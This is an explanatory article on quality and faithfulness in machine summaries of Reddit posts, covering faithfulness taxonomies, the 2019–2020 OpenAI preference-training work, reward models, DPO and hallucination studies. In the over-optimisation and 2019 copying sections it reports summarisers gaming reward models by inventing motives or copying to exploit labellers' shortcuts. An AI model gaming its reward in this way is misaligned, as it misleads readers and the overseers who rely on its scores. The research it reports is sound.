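# Quality and faithfulness in machine summaries of Reddit posts

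## What makes a summary good, and what makes it faithful

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to turn a long text into a short one. Extractive summaries copy passages from the source, while abstractive summaries, the kind language models mostly write, put the content into new words. Researchers have tested abstractive summarisers on news, meetings and chat logs, and since 2017 on posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often describe a personal problem and ask strangers for advice. Many posters add a short summary headed TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read". Researchers can use it as a reference summary, which is a human-written summary for training a model or comparing with its output.

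Quality here means how good people find a summary overall, or a trained model's estimate of that. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. A summary can be high in quality but unfaithful, because rewording a post can introduce new content. For example, a language model can make a summary smoother and more informative by adding a motive, feeling or cause that the poster never mentioned. An unstated inference is a plausible addition that the post neither states nor makes certain.

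### An invented post and three summaries

Here is an invented post, on a subject that is ordinary enough for Reddit's advice forums:

> My roommate (24F) and I (25F) have shared a flat for two years. Last month she started locking her bedroom door and eating dinner in there. On Sunday I asked if something was wrong and she said she was just tired. Our lease runs out in August, and the landlord wants to know by Friday if we're renewing. I'd like to stay but I can't cover the rent by myself. Should I ask her straight out if she's planning to leave?

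And three invented summaries of it:

> Summary A: Our lease runs out in August, and the landlord wants to know by Friday if we're renewing.
>
> Summary B: My roommate has started locking her door and eating dinner in her room. The landlord wants our answer on the lease by Friday and I can't afford the flat alone. Do I just ask her if she's moving out?
>
> Summary C: The roommate I split the rent with has been avoiding me since last month because she wants to move out, and I'm hurt. The landlord wants our answer on the lease by Friday. Should I ask her about it?

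Summary A copies one sentence from the post, so it is completely faithful, but it is nearly useless because it leaves out the roommate. Summary B is a paraphrase, and specific words in the post support each part of it. Summary C probably reads best because it includes a cause and an emotion and forms a coherent story.

It also contains several claims that need separate checking. The landlord's deadline and, roughly, the closing question are in the post, but the claim that the roommate "wants to move out" is not. The poster doesn't know whether this is true and is thinking of asking. The only explanation anyone offers in the post is tiredness. The claim may well be true, but it is unsupported, and adding it is harmful because a stranger who reads only C will give advice about a roommate who is leaving, when the sensible advice may be to find out first.

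"I'm hurt" has no support either, as the poster mentions no feeling. "Avoiding me" is harder to judge. A locked door and dinners in the bedroom look like avoidance, but a tired or ill person might behave the same way. "The roommate I split the rent with" is an inference, since the poster never writes that her roommate pays anything. But two people share the flat and one of them can't cover the rent by herself, so practically every reader will conclude that the other pays part of it. Nobody would complain about the phrase, even though a parent could be paying instead.

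C contains no outright contradiction. It would have one if it put the end of the lease in June.

### Sorting the claims

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines these distinctions exactly. D is the document, s is a sentence of the summary, and E is world knowledge found in neither. "Entails" means that s must be true if D is true. The examples in the table apply the paper's classes to the invented post.

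| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D entails s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation or state in s | The landlord wants an answer by Friday |
| Implicitly supported | D entails s, but without such an equivalent | The roommate is younger than the poster |
| Contradicting | D entails that s is false | The lease ends in June |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do | The roommate pays part of the rent (arguably) |
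| Fabricated | D does not contradict s, and D and E together do not entail it | The roommate wants to move out |

They add an "ambiguous" label for a sentence whose different readings fall into different classes. Two annotators applied the scheme to 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries of passages in existing test collections. They found that the document supported 74% of the sentences, while 9% were out-dependent and about 15% were unfaithful. Most of the unfaithful sentences (12% of the total) were fabrications, which a checker that looked only for contradictions would miss.

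The table includes the word "arguably" because no web page establishes that this roommate pays rent. The standard example of an out-dependent claim from Ding and colleagues is a golfer who wore a green jacket in the document and won the Masters Tournament in the summary. Anyone can look that up, and the annotators had to cite a web page whenever they used the label. The roommate claim relies instead on a generalisation about how flatmates usually live, which has exceptions. Reddit posts describe many situations where readers rely on similar generalisations.

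### Why acceptable inferences are disputed

*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which a summary is faithful only if the source entails it. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from factuality, which requires only that a claim be true of the world. If the roommate really did want to move out, C would be factual on that point but still clearly unfaithful.

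But under strict entailment, a summary can't include conclusions that ordinary readers draw without noticing. In an example from Koupaee and colleagues, a boy's parents rescue him from a pit before the emergency services arrive, according to the document. In the summary, the parents "jumped in" and pulled him out, but they may have used a rope. Koupaee and colleagues label such cases "implicit reasoning" and treat them as ambiguous, neither clearly faithful nor clearly unfaithful. Linguists working with them found ambiguity in 131 of 770 summary sentences about public meetings, and implicit reasoning accounted for 29% of those.

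Older research on textual entailment used a looser test, under which a text entails a claim if a person reading the text would typically conclude that the claim is most probably true. "Split the rent with" passes that test easily, and "avoiding me" might pass. A suspicious reader could even accept "wants to move out", so the looser test is risky for claims about other people's motives.

In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) offer the best defence of including some inferences that the source doesn't state. They found that language models summarising everyday conversations often added details that nobody had mentioned but that the circumstances suggested. For example, in a conversation about who will pick up Johnny from kindergarten, nobody says whose child he is, but GPT-4's summary calls him "their son". They call this "circumstantial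 inference". It made up roughly 38% of the errors they found in summaries by two large language models, against 1% for BART, an older and smaller model trained on example summaries. They argue that such inferences can be reasonable, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that cooperative speakers give as much information as is needed and no more. Parents don't tell each other that Johnny is their son because they both already know it, so a summary that includes this is stating what the speakers took for granted.

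The argument applies only to facts that the poster left out because everybody can guess them, such as who pays the rent. She left out her roommate's motive because she doesn't know it, so readers can't recover it by assuming that she skipped the obvious. A Reddit poster also writes for strangers, with whom she shares much less than a couple do, so she has more reason to write down whatever matters. Ferracane and colleagues themselves say that whether an inference is acceptable depends on the setting, because inferring diabetes from a patient's talk of blood sugar is more consequential than inferring a family tie.

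Annotators disagree about claims that a reader could infer from a text but that the text doesn't state. People who compared paragraphs for the *X-PARADE* dataset (2023) agreed strongly about which information was the same and which was new, but less about what a reader could infer. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) has a category, "probabilistic enrichment", for content that is likely but not definitely true. Annotators who make the inference will mark the claim as entailed, those who don't will mark it as undecided, and the paper treats both labels as warranted. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues against treating such disagreements as noise, because they follow reproducible patterns that come from legitimate differences of interpretation. If that is right, more careful annotators won't make the disagreement go away, and somebody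 has to decide in advance which inferences count.

A second difficulty is that raters who give one verdict on a whole summary may not follow the usual rule, under which a single unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias*. They had five language models score each sentence of a summary separately, then compared the lowest score and the average score with the human verdicts in four existing test sets. The average matched the human verdicts better for all five models on two of the sets, and for three of the five on the other two. The researchers also reviewed some summaries that people had judged faithful although all five models had objected to at least one sentence. Of the 78 sentences in question, 61 were unfaithful. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is faithful.

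None of the four sets is specific to Reddit, and the correlations are modest, but the result is still a good reason to check C claim by claim. Claims within the same sentence are worth checking separately too, because Zhang and colleagues found unsupported claims in sentences that people had marked as faithful. C's opening sentence contains at least four claims.

### Four ways to rate a Reddit summary

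Much of the work on Reddit summaries draws on a rating scheme from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which paid labellers scored summaries from 1 to 7 on four axes.

| Axis | What the labeller judges | A score of 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How easy the summary is to understand on its own | It is perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | Whether its factual content matches the post | It has no incorrect statements or misleading implications |
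| Coverage | How much of the post's important information it contains | It has everything needed to understand the situation |
| Overall quality | How well it represents the post, all things considered | It is an excellent representation |

Only accuracy measures faithfulness. A labeller can judge coherence without reading the post. Judging coverage means checking whether the summary includes the post's important material, while judging accuracy means checking each statement in the summary against the post. A would get full marks for accuracy and very few for coverage. C is coherent and covers a good deal, and its only problem is accuracy.

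Under the accuracy rubric, a summary that adds even a small detail the post does not mention can get at most 5. One substantial addition brings it down to 4, and the motive in C is surely substantial. Read literally, the rubric would also take points off for "split the rent with", because it makes no exception for inferences that every reader accepts.

Overall quality can include all the other axes and anything else the labeller thinks important, with no fixed weights. Labellers who compared two summaries, instead of scoring one, had a rough order of priorities that put accuracy below "essence" (is this a good representation of the post?) and clarity. Stiennon and colleagues do write that they judge quality by how "faithfully" a summary conveys the post to someone who can't see it, but they use the word in a wide sense that includes not leaving things out.

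An example from Stiennon and colleagues shows that accuracy can conflict with capturing the essence of a post. A bride-to-be writes that she is anxious about shopping for a dress because she may break down over her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along. In one summary, she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. The other includes only her fear of crying and giving offence. The researchers judged the first inaccurate, because she never explicitly mentions doubts about trying on dresses, and the second entirely accurate but missing the essence of the post. Four labellers preferred the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. The researchers picked this case by hand to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how often the trade-off occurs, but it does show that a labeller asked for the better summary can reasonably choose the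 less faithful one.

### Training on preferences

Choices like those are also training data. A preference pair consists of two summaries of one post, with the better one marked. Before using such pairs, developers usually train a language model to imitate example summaries, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then use the pairs to train it to write summaries that people prefer.

One route goes through a judge model, a model trained to give a summary a score. When its score drives further training, it is called a reward model. Write x for the post, y⁺ for the preferred summary, y⁻ for the other one, and r(x, y) for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about choices between two options, makes the chance that a person prefers y⁺ depend only on the gap between the scores. Training minimises the loss

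$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap into a probability, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. If the reward model scores B one point higher than C, it predicts that people will prefer B about 73% of the time. The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the labeller chose B and 1.31 if the labeller chose C, in which case training will shift the scores towards C. The formula does not include the reason for the choice, so the reward model gets the same signal whether the labeller liked C for its clarity and overlooked the motive or liked it because of the motive.

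Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write summaries that score well. Left alone, it would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for a summary is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

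where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to summary y of post x, π_ref is the same for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the summaries the model writes, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence "KL penalty". With β at 0.05, a summary that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.15 points.

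The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single way of writing. It also keeps the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. When Stiennon and colleagues let a model drift too far from its starting point, predicted preference kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less and less. The penalty does not directly protect faithfulness, though, because a model that already adds motives to its summaries at the start can keep doing so without being penalised.

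Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) sets out the derivation. For any reward, the KL-penalised objective has a best possible model, and one can turn that relation around to express the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

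The term Z(x) is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the post. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same post, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

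At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the implied preference is 50%. Training lowers the loss by making y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than it was in the starting model.

### Two objectives at once

Nothing so far requires the mark on a pair to mean "better overall". Labellers or judge models can mark one set of pairs for quality and another for faithfulness, and each set then has its own loss. To train on both, developers choose objective weights, numbers between zero and one that add up to one. In the notation of Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapted to this case, the combined loss is

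$$\mathcal{L} = w_q\,\mathcal{L}_q + w_f\,\mathcal{L}_f, \qquad w_q + w_f = 1$$

with q for quality and f for faithfulness. Other methods apply the weights to two reward scores instead of two losses.

Suppose the quality label favours C and the faithfulness label favours B. The two DPO losses then contain the same expression with opposite signs. For this pair alone, the weighted sum is lowest when the model's implied preference for C equals w_q. With equal weights that is 50%, where training began, so the pair has no net effect. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* analyses the same weighted sum, under the name conservative DPO, for pairs on which raters are divided. A model trains on thousands of pairs, and many of them will not conflict. But where the two losses require opposite changes to the model, there may be no change that improves both, and Chen and colleagues point out that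 a weighted sum then favours one objective at the other's expense.

One of the resulting models dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of outcomes that such models reach. Suppose four models have quality and faithfulness scores of (80, 60), (70, 75), (65, 70) and (50, 90). The second model dominates the third, so there is no reason to use the third. The other three are Pareto optimal, and their scores form the front. Choosing among them requires a judgment about how much quality to give up for how much faithfulness, which the scores don't determine.

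To trace a front, researchers vary the weights on the objectives and plot the results. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) does this for summaries of Reddit posts, moving from all the weight on one objective to all of it on the other in steps of a tenth. It describes the two objectives as stating the post's main point briefly and adding nothing that the post does not state. The plot shows only the models that the training method found. Chen and colleagues explain that their method is guaranteed to approach only "Pareto-critical" points, where no small change to the model improves every objective at once, and that a better model may exist further away.

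If one model scored best on both quality and faithfulness, the Pareto front would be a single point, with no trade-off between the two. Judge models usually produce the scores on both axes, so a sloping front can result from how they score as well as from the summaries themselves.

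## 2017 to 2020: Reddit posts and training on human judgements

Most research on summarising Reddit posts builds on the dataset introduced in *TL;DR: Mining Reddit to Learn Automatic Summarization* (Völske and colleagues, 2017). Völske and colleagues searched a large crawl of Reddit for posts whose writers had added a TL;DR, then separated the TL;DR from the rest of the post. This gave them a source text and a reference summary without paying anyone to write one. Stiennon and colleagues, who later used the dataset, put its size at about 3 million posts.

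### What posters add to their own summaries

A hired summariser knows only what is in the post, but the poster knows the whole situation and can put any of it in the TL;DR. In one post that Stiennon and colleagues reprint, an 18-year-old has been out with a girl from school three times and can't tell whether she thinks of it as a relationship. His TL;DR includes the sentences "Feelings were obviously mutual" and "Took it slow due to exams". The post mentions exams, but never as a reason for taking things slowly, and he is more or less asking whether the feelings are mutual. The TL;DR got 4 out of 7 for accuracy, 7 for coverage and 6 for overall quality.

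Other TL;DRs exaggerate. One man writes in his post that he is "a bit scared" about a date at the beach, but in his TL;DR he is "terrified". Some TL;DRs begin with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", so they are probably afterthoughts. Others are hardly summaries. For example, a long post about the singer Emma Blackery has the TL;DR "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

This matters for supervised fine-tuning on the TL;DRs. The 18-year-old writes "due to exams" from memory, but a model that has learned to write such phrases can only guess. The examples don't show how common the problem is, though, and the OpenAI researchers who worked with these TL;DRs in 2019 found them accurate.

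### 2019: summarisers that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human choices between summaries. Labellers saw a Reddit post with four summaries and picked the best. Their written instructions covered faithfulness, as the only fault listed was including information that doesn't appear in the text. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained GPT-2 to score well on it. They collected about 60,000 choices in all, continuing to gather new ones as GPT-2 changed.

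On Reddit posts, the resulting model copied 71% of its sentences straight from the source, although it learned to skip openings such as "hi" and "okay, so". The researchers compared it with GPT-2 before any of this training, a version fine-tuned on the TL;DRs, and a version that had both kinds of training. They checked 30 summaries from each model by hand, counting a summary as accurate only if the post supported every statement in it. The table combines these counts with the copying figures from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the same experiments. For the last column, three labellers voted on each of 1,024 posts.

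| Source of the summaries | Sentences not copied from the post | Accurate summaries out of 30 | How often labellers preferred them to the copying model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96.3% | 6 | 4% |
| Fine-tuned on TL;DRs | 96.9% | 8 | 3% |
| Fine-tuned on TL;DRs, then on human choices | 94.0% | 11 | 20% |
| Trained on human choices only (the copying model) | 29.0% | 26 | – |
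| Posters' own TL;DRs | 98.9% | not counted | 4% |

Thirty summaries is a small sample, and the people judging them had built the models. Even so, the gap between 26 and 11 is too wide to be luck, though luck could easily explain the gap between 8 and 11.

Most of the mistakes were easier to judge than plausible inferences that a post leaves unstated. Ziegler and colleagues write that the fine-tuned models "paraphrase badly", often swapping names or combining sentences in ways that make them false. In the post about Emma Blackery, for example, a musician says he has no idea why her songs move him so much, envies her ability, and can't listen for hours on end because the music upsets him. The model fine-tuned on TL;DRs wrote that he was jealous of her music and had no clue why. The model with both kinds of training wrote that he wished he could listen to her all the time. The copying model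 reproduced four sentences from the post almost word for word. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence that a weak model is safer when it copies, but much weaker evidence about a strong model that paraphrases well and adds a motive.

Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 already copied sometimes, those summaries were accurate, and nobody had told the labellers to penalise copying, so training reinforced it.

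The second explanation is that the labellers' judgements may have been flawed. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of a post to the poster's own TL;DR 97% of the time, but the researchers thought the TL;DRs captured the overall message better. They suspected that labellers who wanted to work quickly were treating copying as a sign of accuracy, a rule OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it". Checking whether a sentence appears in the post is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true. Two researchers picked the same summary out of four about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time, which fits this suspicion but doesn't prove it.

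If the suspicion is right, the labellers' choices measured faithfulness fairly well and quality badly. A reward model trained on those choices would then show no conflict between faithfulness and quality, because it would not have learned what the researchers meant by a good summary.

### 2020: new data and better-trained labellers

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, set out to fix this. They first filtered the dataset, removing duplicates, comments, posts from forums that a general reader wouldn't understand, posts on subjects such as suicide, and posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That left 287,790 posts. They then removed posts whose TL;DR was an afterthought, was very profane, or fell outside the range of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169.

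The length limit was meant to stop length from influencing the quality judgements too much. It also removed many poor TL;DRs, because those under 16 tokens were usually bad.

About two-thirds of the remaining posts concern relationships, and more than half come from a single forum, r/relationships. This makes the dataset a hard test of faithfulness, because posters there are often trying to work out what a partner, friend or parent is thinking, and a summariser has many chances to supply an answer they don't have.

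OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they had less reason to rush. Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. On one subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

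The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons, most with a judgement from only one labeller. It records which summary each labeller preferred, but not whether accuracy was the reason.

### What the reward model learned

The reward model began as a copy of the supervised summariser with an added output that gave a single score. After training it on the comparisons, the researchers shifted its scores so that the posters' TL;DRs averaged zero. They then tested it on summaries they had altered in known ways.

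The reward model was good at detecting some kinds of unfaithfulness. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

Another test added something closer to an unstated inference. The researchers took TL;DRs from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the version with the invented question about two-thirds of the time. Most of its training posts asked for advice, so it had presumably learned that good summaries end that way. The larger model preferred the original TL;DR about three-quarters of the time, which is better but still a lot of mistakes for such an obvious addition. None of the reported tests added a motive or a feeling.

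### Did accuracy fall as quality rose?

The researchers used the reward model to train summarisers of the same two sizes, starting from models already fine-tuned on TL;DRs. Labellers preferred the smaller summariser's summaries to the posters' TL;DRs 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the larger summariser's about 70% of the time, and gave 45% of its summaries a perfect 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the TL;DRs.

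The models trained on human feedback scored higher on average than the supervised ones on all four axes, including accuracy, with the biggest gain in coverage. Across models, coverage correlated closely with overall quality, while coherence was high for all of them. Stiennon and colleagues plot the averages as bars without printing the values, but they print individual scores for three posts that they didn't pick by hand. Each cell in the table gives the scores for the three posts in order.

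| Summary | Overall quality | Accuracy | Coherence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster's own TL;DR | 6, 6, 7 | 7, 4, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7 |
| First two sentences of the post | 3, 1, 2 | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 3, 2, 7 | 5, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 3, 2, 7 |
| Human-feedback model, 1.3 billion | 5, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 5, 7, 7 |
| Human-feedback model, 6.7 billion | 5, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7 |

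Three posts are too few to establish an average, but they illustrate how the scores work. Copying the first two sentences of a post gets full marks for accuracy but makes a nearly useless summary. The supervised model's summary got a 5 for accuracy because it wrongly says the poster was "scheduled for the wrong week", when she had been left off the work schedule.

The accuracy scores also look generous. In the second post, the 18-year-old asks whether going out several times implies being a couple and, separately, whether he should ask if she likes him the way he likes her. The larger human-feedback model merged the two questions, so in its summary he wonders whether his asking her out implies that she likes him. The summary still got 7 for accuracy despite this error.

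OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) gives one accuracy figure for the smaller model's summaries: labellers scored 7% of them at 4 or below. The share with any unsupported claim is probably higher, because under the rubric a summary with a small unsupported detail can still get a 5.

The 2020 results are best read as showing that accuracy, as labellers scored it, rose with quality on average. The two could still conflict. The supervised models were poor enough that training could improve both at once, so they started well short of the Pareto front, where improving one means worsening the other. A trade-off would appear only among models near the front, or between two good summaries of the same post, as when four of seven labellers preferred an inaccurate summary of the bride-to-be's post.

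### From copying to free writing

The 2019 model was faithful because it copied, while the 2020 models wrote more freely and people liked their summaries more. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the percentage of a summary's two-word sequences that also appear in the post in the same order. The figure was 46% for the larger human-feedback model and 49% for the supervised model of the same size, so the improvement in quality did not come from copying more. The smaller human-feedback model scored 53%, slightly above its supervised counterpart.

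Labellers' preferences also changed between 2019, when they rated the opening sentences of a post highly, and 2020, when they rated such extracts poorly. They still slightly preferred copying. Given two summaries from the smaller supervised model, they chose the one that copied more 58% of the time, but with the larger human-feedback model this fell to 53%, close to chance.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that people gave up some faithfulness in exchange for better writing. The 2020 models were bigger and started from supervised fine-tuning, and their labellers were better trained. The closest 2019 model is the one with both kinds of training, which also wrote freely and was accurate only 11 times out of 30. Compared with that model, the 2020 summarisers seem more faithful. The 2019 researchers also judged accuracy differently, failing a summary for any unsupported statement,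 while the 2020 labellers used a seven-point scale.

### The effect of length

Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models adapted by writing up to the longest length allowed. To find out how much of the improvement came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It predicts the choice between summaries from two models, A and B, from which models wrote them and from the ratio of their lengths. In symbols,

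$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

where θ is a number fitted for each model, ℓ is the length of a summary, γ is the fitted effect of length, and σ is the function that turned score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero, and what remains is the preference with length controlled.

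OpenAI reports in a blog post that controlling for length reduces the preference for the larger human-feedback model's summaries over the posters' TL;DRs from 70% to 65%, so most of the advantage remains. Length accounts for a larger share, about a third, of the difference between this model and the supervised model of the same size.

The reward model was more biased toward longer summaries than the labellers were. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it less than two-thirds of the time. This could matter for faithfulness because a longer summary usually makes more claims, any of which could be unsupported. But the length analysis measured only preference, not whether the extra words were faithful.

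### Training too hard on the reward model

The researchers also tested the effect of optimising more strongly for the reward. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained a series of summarisers with weaker and weaker KL penalties. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but eventually they got worse as their scores rose. The most extreme published samples come from a model with a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 18 and 14 for the two final models.

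In one of the test posts, a 28-year-old man asks if he is too old to take up gymnastics. In the over-trained model's summary, he is "stubbornly" putting it off and "citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest", but he does neither in the post. The same model wrote that a landlord was "stubbornly" postponing a fridge repair and that a tenant had offered a "reasonable compromise". Nearly every sample describes somebody as stubborn or obsessive, often after a compromise that isn't in the post, and ends with a misspelled plea for help.

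These summaries are full of invented motives, but the reward model scored them highly. It evidently did not penalise the inventions enough to offset whatever else raised the score. Quality and faithfulness both fell as the score rose. Labellers disliked the summaries, so they were not accepting less faithfulness in return for higher quality.

Milder training may have produced subtler errors. In another summary of the gymnastics post, apparently from a less heavily trained model, the man asks whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA". He does live there, but he mentions it only as an aside, and it has nothing to do with his age. The summary takes all its facts from the post but adds a connection between them that the post doesn't make.

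### How researchers use the data now

The 2019 and 2020 models are very small by the standards of 2026, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to those of current systems. The data remain much more useful. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 method with public code and models, and again found that summaries improved with model size.

Since then, researchers have mostly used the dataset to test general methods of preference training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the 123,169 filtered posts for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) trains on 93,000 preference pairs and applies the same method to dialogue and code. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) aims to learn what an individual user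 likes in a summary.

In many of these tests a language model has replaced the human labeller, so what counts as a good summary depends on the wording of its instructions. The instructions vary a great deal in how much they say about faithfulness:

- *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) asks which summary better covers the most important points without irrelevant details. It wants summaries to be "precise and concise" but doesn't mention unsupported claims.
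- *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a strict definition of faithfulness, under which the source must entail every statement. It is one of four criteria, and GPT-4 has to combine them all into a single choice.
- *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reuses the four axes from 2020, including accuracy, almost word for word.

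Summaries could win more often under the first prompt while containing more invented motives, and the win rate alone wouldn't show this. The win rate also depends on what the summaries are compared with. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses GPT-4 to compare new summaries with the posters' own TL;DRs, some of which, like the 18-year-old's, contain claims that the post doesn't support.

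Research directly on faithfulness also uses these posts. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) tests its method on news and on the Reddit data, with 116,722 Reddit posts for training. The posts average 313 words and the summaries 31. The paper reports two automatic measures of factuality as well as ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording a summary shares with the reference. A summary of the 18-year-old's post would score higher on ROUGE-L if it included "due to exams".

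## 2020 to 2023: how faithfulness falls as wording moves away from the source

The Reddit summariser of 2019 was accurate mostly because it copied. Over the next few years, several groups measured how faithfulness changes as a summary moves away from the wording of its source. Most of them used news articles, which rarely depend on people's private thoughts, so their error rates don't apply to Reddit posts. The general pattern and the reasons for it may still apply.

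### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC news articles. The reference summary for each article is the introductory sentence its journalist wrote. For 500 articles, three trained annotators read the reference and the summaries from four models, and marked any words that the rest of the article didn't support.

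Researchers call this unsupported content "hallucination". An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the source. One of the articles reports that Zac Goldsmith will be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, probably against Labour's Sadiq Khan. One model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the job but doesn't describe him as a former mayor. Another model called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is extrinsic because that name isn't in the article.

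The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one of the same words.

| Writer of the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, a network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer (the design behind today's language models) | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
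| Transformer pretrained on other text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists (the reference summaries) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists' sentences contained unsupported content about as often as the models' did. But the journalists knew the story, so what they added was presumably true. Annotators checked the models' extrinsic additions against Wikipedia and Google and found that over 90% were wrong.

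The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations doesn't fit unstated inferences very well. In summary C of the invented roommate post, "I'm hurt" is extrinsic. "She wants to move out" is closer to intrinsic, because the poster asks whether this is true and the summary states it as fact. A count of extrinsic hallucinations would therefore miss some invented motives and include many wrong names and dates.

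Maynez and colleagues also used an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to choose among the four models' summaries. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9%, for the pretrained Transformer alone, to 31.5%, but lowered ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the reference, from 38.4 to 35.9. The drop is weak evidence of a conflict between quality and faithfulness, because the other three models had lower ROUGE scores to begin with and most of the references contained unsupported content themselves. The researchers also warn that a system could score well on the classifier by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

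### Human ratings of reworded sentences

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) compared XSum with CNN/DM, a news dataset whose reference summaries are bullet-point highlights from CNN and the Daily Mail. They left out any summary sentence that a model had copied in one piece, then asked people whether 200 of each model's remaining sentences were faithful. They measured rewording by the percentage of three-word sequences that don't appear in the article.

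| Training data | Model | New three-word sequences | Faithfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | Pointer-generator | 13% | 70% |
| CNN/DM | FastRL | 50% | 68% |
| CNN/DM | BottomUp | 42% | 64% |
| CNN/DM | BertSum | 39% | 95% |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 97% | 40% |
| XSum | Convolutional network | 99% | 39% |
| XSum | BertSum | 98% | 61% |

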